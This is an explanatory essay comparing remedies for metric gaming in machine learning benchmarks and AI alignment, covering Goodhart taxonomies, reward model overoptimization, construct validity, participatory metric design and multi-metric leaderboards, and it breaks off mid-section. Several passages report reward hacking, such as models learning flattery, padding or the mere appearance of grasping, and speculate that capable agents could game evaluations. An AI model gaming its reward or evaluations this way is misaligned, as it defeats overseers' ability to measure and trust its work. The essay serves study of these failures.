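# Remedies for metric gaming in machine learning and in AI alignment, compared by the Goodhart failure they address

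## How a measure fails when it is optimized, and where a remedy can act

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people use it to guide decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down after the authorities began to use them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, as Majka and El-Mhamdi recount in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

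Machine learning is prone to this because most current AI approaches center on optimizing a metric, as Thomas pointed out in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019). People who build and criticize AI evaluations have responded mostly with better testing. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have responded mostly with changes to training and oversight. The two sets of remedies are hard to compare when "Goodhart's law" is treated as a single idea, because it covers several different failures, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

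### Goals, proxies and rewards

Nobody can observe a teacher's effectiveness directly, so many American school districts use statistical models to infer it from changes in students' test scores. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses this example. Effectiveness is the goal, and the change in scores is the proxy, the measure that stands in for it.

The most visible proxy in machine learning is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

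Training also relies on proxies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and score any answer. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score well. This raises the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for the good answers developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists other sources of reward besides human comparisons, including labels from AI systems and programs that check answers automatically.

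Optimization pressure is how strongly someone selects or changes options to raise the proxy. With a language model, the simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers to one question and keeping the answer with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used n as high as 60,000.

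### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from its goal

In a 2017 post, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which a measure fails when it is optimized. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then added more formal models and several subtypes. It uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

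**Regressional Goodhart** comes from error in the proxy. Whoever picks the option with the highest score picks partly for merit and partly for lucky error. Write U for the proxy, V for the goal and X for the error, so that U = V + X. If V and X are independent and normally distributed around zero, an option with score u has an expected goal value of

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

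Suppose the goal and the proxy's error each have variance 1. An option that scores 4 then has an expected goal value of 4 × 1/2 = 2, so half of its score is expected to be error. With a noisier proxy, whose error has variance 4, the expected goal value at the same score is only 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. If both variances are 1 and stronger optimization finds an option that scores 8, the expected goal value and the expected shortfall both double to 4.

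The teacher scores are a real example of a noisy proxy. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York middle-school teacher with more than 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A district that gave bonuses to everyone above 90 would have been paying largely for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the milder example of a basketball team drafted on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the team will still be worse than the general trend predicts. Replacing the naive estimate with a Bayesian one, which shrinks 4 to 2 in the example above, removes the predictable shortfall. It doesn't change which option is chosen, at least when every option has the same amount of error.

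Based on this arithmetic, Garrabrant advises continuing to choose the highest score, since no better choice is available, and looking for a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. For an unbiased estimate of the result, Garrabrant recommends a second proxy whose error is independent of the first's. Among options that score 4 on the first proxy, the second will average 2, which is their true average. Developers do the same when they set data aside for testing.

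Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and found that when they optimized language models against the smaller ones, the gold score rose and then fell. If the kind of error described above were the only problem, more optimization would always bring more of the goal, though less than the score indicated. So either the errors didn't meet the formula's assumptions, or another mechanism was at work. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove for one case that rare, huge errors can reduce the goal by themselves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the falling stretch, where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, and notes that others have found the same rise and fall in training methods that don't use a reward model.

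Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to **extremal Goodhart**, in which optimization leads to cases unlike those where proxy and goal were correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions. In one, the relationship fitted to a limited range of data is too simple. For instance, a straight line may fit where the curvature is too small to notice, but selection then moves to where the curvature matters. In the other, the relationship itself changes at a threshold, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. The goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to the threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant beyond it.

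Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. That reward model is hypothetical, but in other experiments they saw optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Garrabrant illustrates geometrically how this differs from mere noise. He takes two positively correlated normal variables centred on zero, a proxy and a goal, and allows only the points inside a large circle around the origin. If we draw a few points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, its goal value will probably be high too. If we draw an astronomical number, the point we keep will lie close to the edge of the circle, where the proxy is as large as it can be and the goal is zero, no better than the average of a random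 draw. His remedies therefore limit optimization. Regularization penalizes solutions for straying too far, and quantilization picks at random among good options instead of taking the best.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated in the data, but an intervention raises the proxy without raising the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the cases by where in the causal chain someone intervenes. A teacher who drills test-taking skills acts on a common cause of the scores on two tests, and the score on one is then a weaker predictor of the score on the other. Someone can also act on a link between the goal and the metric, or on the metric alone, as when a teacher who controls the marks changes them.

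Garrabrant admitted that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues supply a hypothetical one, also about length, in which long answers were better in the training data only because informative answers tend to be long. A model that learns to pad its answers then gains reward without becoming more informative. The same padding can therefore have two causes, which need different remedies. Limiting optimization preserves the benefit if length helps up to a point, but if length never helped, even a little padding is waste, and the reward model has to stop rewarding length. Training a model on a benchmark's own test items is arguably a plainer example, since it raises the score without necessarily improving the ability being tested.

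One way to avoid causal Goodhart is to choose among things that already exist instead of changing them to score better. Garrabrant observes that picking the best of several finished algorithms by their results on random test inputs cannot produce causal Goodhart, because the choice does not affect how they perform. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely and apply it to selection as well. When someone must act on the proxy, Garrabrant recommends first working out the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal.

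**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a second agent, with a different goal, who knows which proxy the decision-maker will use. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the decision-maker's metric is the goal plus an error X, as before. The agent selects options first, favoring those with a high value of its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, that product has no correlation with the agent's goal across all options. But the decision-maker then keeps only high scorers, for which X is mostly positive, and among those the product and the agent's goal rise together. The agent's selection therefore favors its own goal among the options the decision-maker keeps. The related cobra effect requires only a badly aimed incentive, not a prior conflict. It is named after a possibly apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them.

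On the benchmark side, the second agent can be a firm that wants a high rank more than a fair comparison. On the training side, it would be the model itself. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not extrapolate to stronger ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) offers an explicit conjecture about what could come next. An AI agent facing a fixed evaluation shifts effort toward whatever the evaluation covers, and better coverage helps. A more capable agent might also produce work that is harder to assess, reducing the coverage faster than its overseers can extend it.

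Garrabrant acknowledges that he has little to offer against adversarial Goodhart. He thinks keeping the proxy secret may work against people, but doubts it would work against a superintelligent adversary. He also suggests choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that no adversary can influence the result. He warns that this is not a good plan, and one obvious reason is that optimizing so hard risks extremal Goodhart.

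*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is far too broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal categories, and perhaps the causal one, are defined statistically. This mixture makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap or that they cover every case. The post's author has since accepted the mixture, because no single formalism seems to fit, but still wants the adversarial category split up. Manheim conceded in reply that the category needed more work, and added that every failure involving several agents operates through one of the single-agent failures, with misaligned goals or poor coordination as the cause. If he is right, describing a remedy as protecting "against adversarial Goodhart" is incomplete without saying who the adversary is and which weakness in the proxy that adversary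 exploits.

The post also denies that the regressional case is Goodhart's law. Seven-foot players are better on average than shorter ones, so height is still a good but imperfect measure, as it was before. This argument has some merit. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when goal and error are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal fades to zero among the highest scorers, but the expected goal keeps rising if the goal varies more than the error. They call this situation benign. For choosing a remedy, the name matters less than the fact that regressional error by itself is a reason to discount the score but not to stop optimizing.

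### When the measure was wrong from the start

Much of what critics of metrics object to fits none of the four Goodhart failures. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health problems, and use models to find the patients who would benefit most. Many of these models assume that the patients with the greatest future costs have the greatest need, but costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. Jacobs and Wallach draw on an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

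Nobody had gamed the measure, and the result would have been no fairer if the model had predicted costs perfectly. This is construct invalidity, in which the proxy misses the goal before anyone optimizes it. Jacobs and Wallach compare a measure's reliability to precision in statistics, and its validity to freedom from bias. Construct invalidity therefore differs from the regressional case, where the problem is noise. More data or a second noisy reading can average out noise but can't correct a measure that is off in the same direction every time.

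Social scientists have a set of checks for this, which Jacobs and Wallach adapt to computational systems. A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant to the concept and nothing else, and convergent validity if it agrees with established measures of the same concept. It lacks discriminant validity if it tracks something it should not, as cost tracked race. It has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to construct it. Each kind of validity is a matter of degree, and no measure is validated permanently.

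Many AI benchmarks also lack evidence that they measure what they claim to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented any such evidence. Almost half of the papers that defined their target used a contested definition, such as that of "harmlessness". One of the review's examples is the AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems therefore use convenient numbers, and a good score does not predict performance on larger ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks.

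Alignment researchers describe the same difficulty in other terms. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments capture the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually intend. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. The judges had rewarded the appearance of grasping from the first comparison, so more comparisons from the same judges viewing the same scene would not have fixed the problem.

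### A framework that starts from harms

Unlike Garrabrant, who began with mechanisms, Thomas and Uminsky (2022), in *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*, began with cases in which metrics had hurt or misled people. These include recommendation systems that promoted radicalization, well-loved teachers who were fired because of an algorithm, and essay-grading software that gave good marks to elaborate nonsense. They propose using several metrics instead of one, combining metrics with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of stakeholders, especially those the system will affect most.

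The framework does not identify which mechanism is at fault, and its examples mix several. Watch time on a video site differs from user satisfaction even before anyone optimizes it, which is construct invalidity. A system that promotes whatever keeps people watching then widens the gap, which is a Goodhart effect. Most of the advice is about choosing and interpreting measures, and little of it is about how hard to optimize them. Its support consists of case studies, which are better evidence of the harm than of whether the remedies work. The two literatures were already connected, however, since the paper's 2020 preprint cites Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy and discusses quantilizers, a proposal from alignment research.

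### Who does the optimizing

Many researchers keep the ideas that raise a benchmark score, and firms advertise the results that make their models look good. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways in which this weakens a benchmark: training on public data that contains its items, selective reporting, and tuning a model toward the preferences of its raters. All three can happen without anyone intending to cheat. For example, a team can unknowingly train on test questions that were in the web text it collected. The pressure to raise scores comes from many organizations that do not coordinate, so nobody is in a position to reduce it.

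In training, gradient descent optimizes the reward by adjusting a model's parameters step by step in the direction that improves the score. It has no access to the goal behind the reward, so if flattery or length raises the reward, the adjustments favour flattery or length. There is also no colleague to notice that something looks odd, as there might be when a person games a measure. But a single organization runs the process, can stop it at any point, and keeps a copy of the earlier model.

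This largely explains why the two fields use different remedies. A developer can write a limit on optimization into the training objective, but no one can make a whole research community settle for a moderately good score. Benchmark organizers can keep test questions secret from the people who build models, but developers cannot hide a reward from a training process that works by repeatedly querying it.

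### Where a remedy can act

A remedy can first act when the measure is chosen, and most of the work against construct invalidity has to happen then. *Building less-flawed metrics* quotes four criteria for measures from a report on autonomous vehicles: they should be "valid, feasible, reliable, and non-manipulatable". Designers can check the first three before optimization begins.

They can also combine several measures, hoping that the errors will not coincide. This works like Garrabrant's second proxy if the errors are independent, but the measures' agreement is falsely reassuring when they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn, for example, that crime-risk scores will agree very well with one another if they all treat arrests as a record of crimes.

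Once a test exists, its organizers can protect it by hiding or replacing the items, so that familiarity with the questions is not enough to earn a high score. They can also attack it by searching for cases where the score and the goal diverge, before an optimizer finds them. Developers who train against a reward can limit the optimization, which is the natural response to extremal failures. If a person or another model judges the work, developers can strengthen that judge, which becomes urgent when the work is too long or difficult for the judge to check alone.

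The last place a remedy can act is the reporting of results, where readers learn how far they can rely on a score. Even basic reporting could improve, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models' scores.

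## Involving affected people in choosing what to measure

Checking whether a measure is valid requires some agreement about the goal, and the people an AI system affects may not agree. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, define a model's true quality relative to a population, so the same model can have one quality for the staff of a university department and another for everyone with a computer. Studies of algorithmic fairness often compare a model's scores on a single metric across groups, but Diaz and Madaio claim that different communities may need different metrics, some of which will conflict. Even for one person, the better metric may depend on the task. Developers could rate a text-prediction tool by how fast people write with it or by how many suggestions they accept, and which measure is better may differ between messages to friends and scientific papers. Diaz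 and Madaio argue from existing research and don't measure how often such conflicts occur.

If they are right, developers can find a good metric only by asking the people concerned, not just by thinking harder about it. Participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their own jobs, offers methods for doing so.

### From the invitation to the metric

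Organizers who want to involve affected people can easily end up inviting people who work with them instead. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a model that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its child-welfare hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official documents and finds that the "external stakeholders" were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Other researchers had recorded the concerns of affected families, but no official document lists those concerns as considered or rejected by the designers. Organizers can also choose stand-ins deliberately, as the municipal project in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) did when it invited ombudsmen and civil-society organizations because they protect citizens from administrative harms.

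Participants might set the goal, choose the measures that represent it, weight those measures, or set the score at which an organization acts. San Francisco's system for assigning children to public schools gave families a narrower role. They could only rank schools, which influenced their own child's placement but not the criteria for assigning places. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) criticizes such rankings as a coarse and incomplete record of what families value. It suggests that families could help order the priority categories, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby.

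Someone then has to combine the answers. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) describes social choice, which uses a mathematical rule to turn individual preferences into a collective ranking. In deliberation, people instead discuss the arguments with one another. The timing matters with both methods because people's views can change while they are giving them. In a resource-allocation project described in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), many participants ended with priorities very different from their initial ones. Someone might at first want resources close to home, then wonder after comparing a few cases whether poverty should count too.

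Participation methods also differ in who can change the result. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) distinguish mediated participation, in which designers collect people's views and keep control of the algorithm, from direct participation, in which those views go straight into the algorithm. Their own project uses direct participation.

### Dividing up donated food

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and other donors, picks an organization to receive each donation, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes more than 100 in a day, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly. But sending food where the need is greatest can mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to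 balance need against distance.

Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. The researchers chose eight criteria that stakeholders had mentioned often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed, including travel time, the neighborhood's poverty rate and access to fresh food, and weeks since an organization's last donation.

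Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The researchers used these choices to fit a model of that person's judgment, in which a recipient's value is a weighted sum of its factors, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and the weights β differ from person to person. Participants could also write their own scoring rule by assigning points to each factor. Fifteen people finished the process and chose between their two models. Ten preferred the fitted model, and five preferred the rule they had written.

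The method of asking affected the priorities people expressed. One staff member wrote a rule that favored poorer recipients, but the paired questions made her think of daily operations, and the model fitted to her answers emphasized travel time. She kept the fitted model because it was closer to what she considered important in practice, though a different procedure might have recorded equity as her main priority.

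When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m recipients, each model gives m − k points to the recipient in position k. Suppose one model ranks three recipients A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Then A gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, B gets 1 + 2 = 3, and C gets 0 + 1 = 1, so B comes first.

The weight of each vote depended on the participant's role. All but one of the participants who discussed the question thought it should, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because the study included only three staff members, each one's model had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for the model of each person from a recipient organization. A dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organizations, along with how each group ranked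 them, and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organization receives them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

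However, the study compared the participants' algorithm with busy dispatchers, not with an algorithm that engineers had designed alone. Choosing eligible recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in equality may have come from dropping the dispatchers' habits. The shift toward poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' criteria mattered, since random choice did not produce it.

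### Public input to a language model's principles

AI companies have run similar exercises on the principles that guide their models. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, called a constitution, and these comparisons replace some of the human judgments used to set the reward. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public supply the principles.

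The 1,002 participants were American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and geography, although the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, and each had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not satisfy, such as having the model report illegal activity.

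To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, then multiplied the two probabilities to get its score. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree, it is about 0.67. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution. The second would be excluded even if the group with 95% agreement were twice as large as the other, which would bring agreement among all participants to 87%. The researchers set the cutoff to obtain 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution.

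They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more, and more of its principles encouraged good behavior rather than discouraging bad behavior.

The two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and language understanding (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the standard one), and on GSM8K (85.6% and 85.2%). On BBQ, which tests whether a model resorts to stereotypes when a question omits the information needed to answer it, the public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions. Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness and slightly favored the standard model on harmlessness, though that difference was barely significant. The public model's answers to opinion surveys were also further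 from Americans' answers, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because of the principles on impartiality.

They had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to handle conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow a given principle.

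OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the Spec and that the company revised it in response to some of the disagreements. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), puts the agreement at 80% and mentions new guidelines on political content. The revisions do not establish that the models' behavior changed.

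### Why people can still game a well-chosen metric

Participation mainly addresses construct invalidity, especially where designers overlooked or misjudged part of the goal. The staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives. Some did, but others gave recipients' needs equal weight, and one staff member began to question her own emphasis on travel time. Had the staff set the criteria alone, they might have built their assumption into the algorithm. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution lacked the public version's specific focus on accessibility. The bias score of the model trained on the public version improved more for disability than for most other dimensions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principles may be the reason.

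Involving affected people does not reduce optimization pressure. Huang and colleagues trained both models for the same number of steps with the same settings, so training optimized as hard for the public's principles as for the company's. One of the public's principles favors the "most friendly" response, and optimizing hard enough for friendliness could produce flattery, no matter who wrote the principle. The refusals may be a mild case of the same problem, because declining to answer is an easy way to look impartial, and it is unclear whether the participants wanted that.

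Recipients of donated food could also exploit a ranking that everyone considered fair. Suppose it favors organizations that have waited a long time since their last donation. An organization could turn down an unappealing load and keep rising in the ranking until it was offered a better one. Its score would rise while its need stayed the same, so this is causal Goodhart exploited by an agent with its own goal. Lee and colleagues recognize that people who help build a system may use what they learn to game it. They doubt that participants could gain by misstating their preferences, since each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions, though they want this tested in practice. Their reasoning about manipulating the vote doesn't apply to an organization that changes its behavior once the ranking is in use.

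### Power, representation and conflict

Critics object that organizations often consult people without giving them any power. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that public input may be ignored, misused or used to justify bad outcomes. Laboratories do keep the final decision. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals from its survey, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Anthropic has since replaced the kind of constitution that Huang and colleagues used as their baseline. It moved away from a simple list in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*), and the new document is 79 pages long (*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that consultation that leads nowhere may wear participants out.

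Affected people may improve a system by advising its designers, even without a veto. Young argues in *Participatory AI begin with the most affected people* that affected communities direct developers toward problems that exist in practice. Such advice can improve the validity of a measure, because a designer can learn about a missing criterion without giving up control. It does less to address concerns about power, and it helps only if it reaches the designer. One algorithm designer interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* reported hardly getting to talk to the participants.

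The people consulted may not represent everyone affected. All but one participant in the food study were white, and none were clients who ate the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that clients rarely knew how the food reached them and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organizations spoke on their behalf. The researchers planned to recruit clients and members of minority groups later. Huang and colleagues had a much more balanced sample, but it was entirely American, and they could not balance it by race. They say organizers should state which public they consulted and not assume that its views are universal. Even a perfectly representative sample can miss the people most at risk, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members among 1,002 participants.

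Aggregation may also hide conflict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement gives each group something close to a veto. But a small minority within either group has no such protection, and the method drops contested statements without settling the dispute.

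Huang and colleagues found little polarization, with the median statement scoring 0.25 on an index from 0 for a one-sided vote to 1 for an even split. However, people can agree on principles and still disagree about how to apply them. In the food study, every group wanted to favor poorer areas, but the groups disagreed about how much that should count against travel time. Showing dispatchers each group's ranking at least keeps such disagreements visible. Diaz and Madaio suggest smaller, more local systems, which could avoid some of these conflicts by not forcing one metric on everyone.

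### Whether participation changed what organizations used

There is little evidence that participation has changed a metric in use, and the food project shows that much of a participatory design can be lost before deployment. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a later tool for dispatchers, which 412 Food Rescue now uses. The tool grew out of a partnership with Lee and another researcher. It removes organizations that are closed or cannot take the food, then gives a higher rank to those that are nearby or have waited longest. The description mentions no stakeholder models or vote. The tool also leaves out neighborhood food insecurity because the data have geographical gaps.

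The nonprofit's staff had weighted distance and waiting time most heavily in the study, while the other groups had given need about as much importance. The ranking leaves out need, a criterion participants cared about, because Food Rescue Hero lacks the data, not because it prefers the staff's view. A coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says the tool has helped spread donations to newer and underserved organizations, though the company gives no figures.

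OpenAI's revisions are a clearer case of public input changing a document that a company uses. *The Right to AI* treats comparing participatory and non-participatory systems, which could show whether participation produces better ones, as research still to be done. Collective Constitutional AI comes closest to such a comparison because its two models differed only in their constitutions. However, participants chose only the principles in the constitution, while the researchers chose the tests used to compare the models.

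## Using several metrics instead of one

Thomas and Uminsky advise using several metrics. A trick that raises one metric will often leave the others unchanged, so anyone who wants to score well on all of them has fewer shortcuts. This works only if the metrics have different flaws and together cover the whole goal. The benefit can also disappear when someone adds the metrics into one number.

### Independent and shared errors

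The arithmetic of regressional Goodhart, in which choosing a high score means choosing partly for error, shows how much extra metrics can help. Suppose the goal has variance 1, and each of k proxies equals the goal plus a normally distributed error that also has variance 1. If the errors are independent, averaging the proxies cuts the error variance to 1/k. Each unit of the averaged score is then worth an expected

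1 / (1 + 1/k)

units of the goal. One proxy gives 0.5 and four give 0.8.

Now suppose that half of each proxy's error variance comes from a flaw they all share. Averaging shrinks only the other half, so the expected value becomes

1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5/k).

Four proxies now give 1/1.625, or about 0.62, and no number of proxies can exceed 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

Averaging several proxies also improves the choice of option, which discounting a single score does not. The best of 100 random options is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the score used to pick it. Picking by one proxy gains about 1.8 units of the goal. Picking by the average of four proxies gains about 2.2 units if their errors are independent and about 2.0 if half their error is shared.

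In the shared case, an option with an average score of 4 has an expected goal value of about 2.5 and an expected error of about 1.5. About 1.2 of that error comes from the shared flaw, so all four metrics overrate the option. The formula also assumes that the options are fixed, but someone who can change an option to raise its score can look for the shared flaw and enlarge it.

### HELM

Most language-model benchmarks in 2022 reported accuracy and left other qualities to separate tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which tested models on the same tasks with seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM had 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language, such as answering questions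 about English-language books. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) tested 30 models from 12 organizations under the same conditions. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. This made selective reporting harder, because developers no longer chose which scenarios their models' results covered. The paper also lists gaps in its evaluation, including question answering in neglected English dialects and metrics for trustworthiness.

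The separate metrics showed weaknesses that accuracy alone did not. On NarrativeQA, a test of understanding stories, the third most accurate model fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers altered the inputs, for example by adding typos. On a collection of tweets, the most accurate model was much worse at predicting African American English than White English. Metrics also conflicted on some tests. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

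HELM's seven metrics reveal more about a model than accuracy alone, but they aren't all independent. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all scenarios. HELM computes robustness and fairness as the worst accuracy over altered versions of the same inputs, such as versions with typos or in another dialect, so all three metrics share any flaw in the underlying questions or answers. If a model has seen a scenario's test items in training, all three scores may rise together. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they had a limited understanding of how often this had happened.

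### From many metrics to one ranking

HELM published the separate results and also ranked the models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beat in each scenario, averaged across scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes this as a Borda count, the rule that combined the rankings in the food-donation project. The rule uses only the order of the models, so it avoids adding scores measured on different scales.

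A weakness of mean win rate is that the order of two models can depend on which others are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three scenarios. If they are the only models, A has a mean win rate of 2/3 and B has 1/3. Then two more models, C and D, are added. Both lose to B on all three scenarios and to A on the two where A beats B, but they beat A on the third. A's mean win rate stays at 2/3, while B's rises to 7/9, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. A developer who could enter several weak versions of a model might exploit this.

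HELM later ranked models by mean score instead of mean win rate on its 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). It did so because mean win rate depends on the set of models and reacts strongly to small differences in scores.

Under either rule, the ranking combines many proxies into one. The rule sets how large a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another, so a developer can take first place without doing well on all of them. An overall score can also hide a large loss when nobody is gaming it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had language models rate conversations about grief, loneliness and similar problems on nine dimensions, each from 1 to 10. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing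 when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, but the overall score fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen rather than solve the problem raised its score for knowing when not to give advice by 3.46 points. The models' ratings agreed only weakly with human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a fall of 2.44 in one of nine equally weighted scores by itself lowers their average by only 0.27.

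Multiplying scores instead of adding them makes a low score harder to offset. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher average than four scores of 0.6 (0.7 against 0.6) but a lower product (about 0.07 against 0.13). Huang, Liu and colleagues used a product of this kind to decide which dimensions to add to their test or drop from it, so that a candidate could not win by sacrificing one quality to improve the others. The product is still a single number to optimize.

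### How many datasets a developer must train on

Gordienko and colleagues measured how well different ranking rules resist a developer who trains on the test data. They treat the leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. Training on a dataset's test items moves the developer's model up that dataset's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order. Social-choice theorists call the equivalent in elections shift bribery, where someone pays voters to move a candidate up their lists. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a dataset takes the same effort however far the model rises.

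They prove that finding the cheapest datasets that would put a model first is NP-hard under the Borda count, and under mean win rate if there are no ties. That means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a particular leaderboard may be easy to rig. Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for two real leaderboards with ordinary optimization software. A developer could also settle for datasets that put its model first but aren't the cheapest.

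The number of datasets needed in practice is therefore the more useful result. For each model, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the fewest datasets its developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training raises the score on each chosen dataset to 100% and leaves all other scores unchanged.

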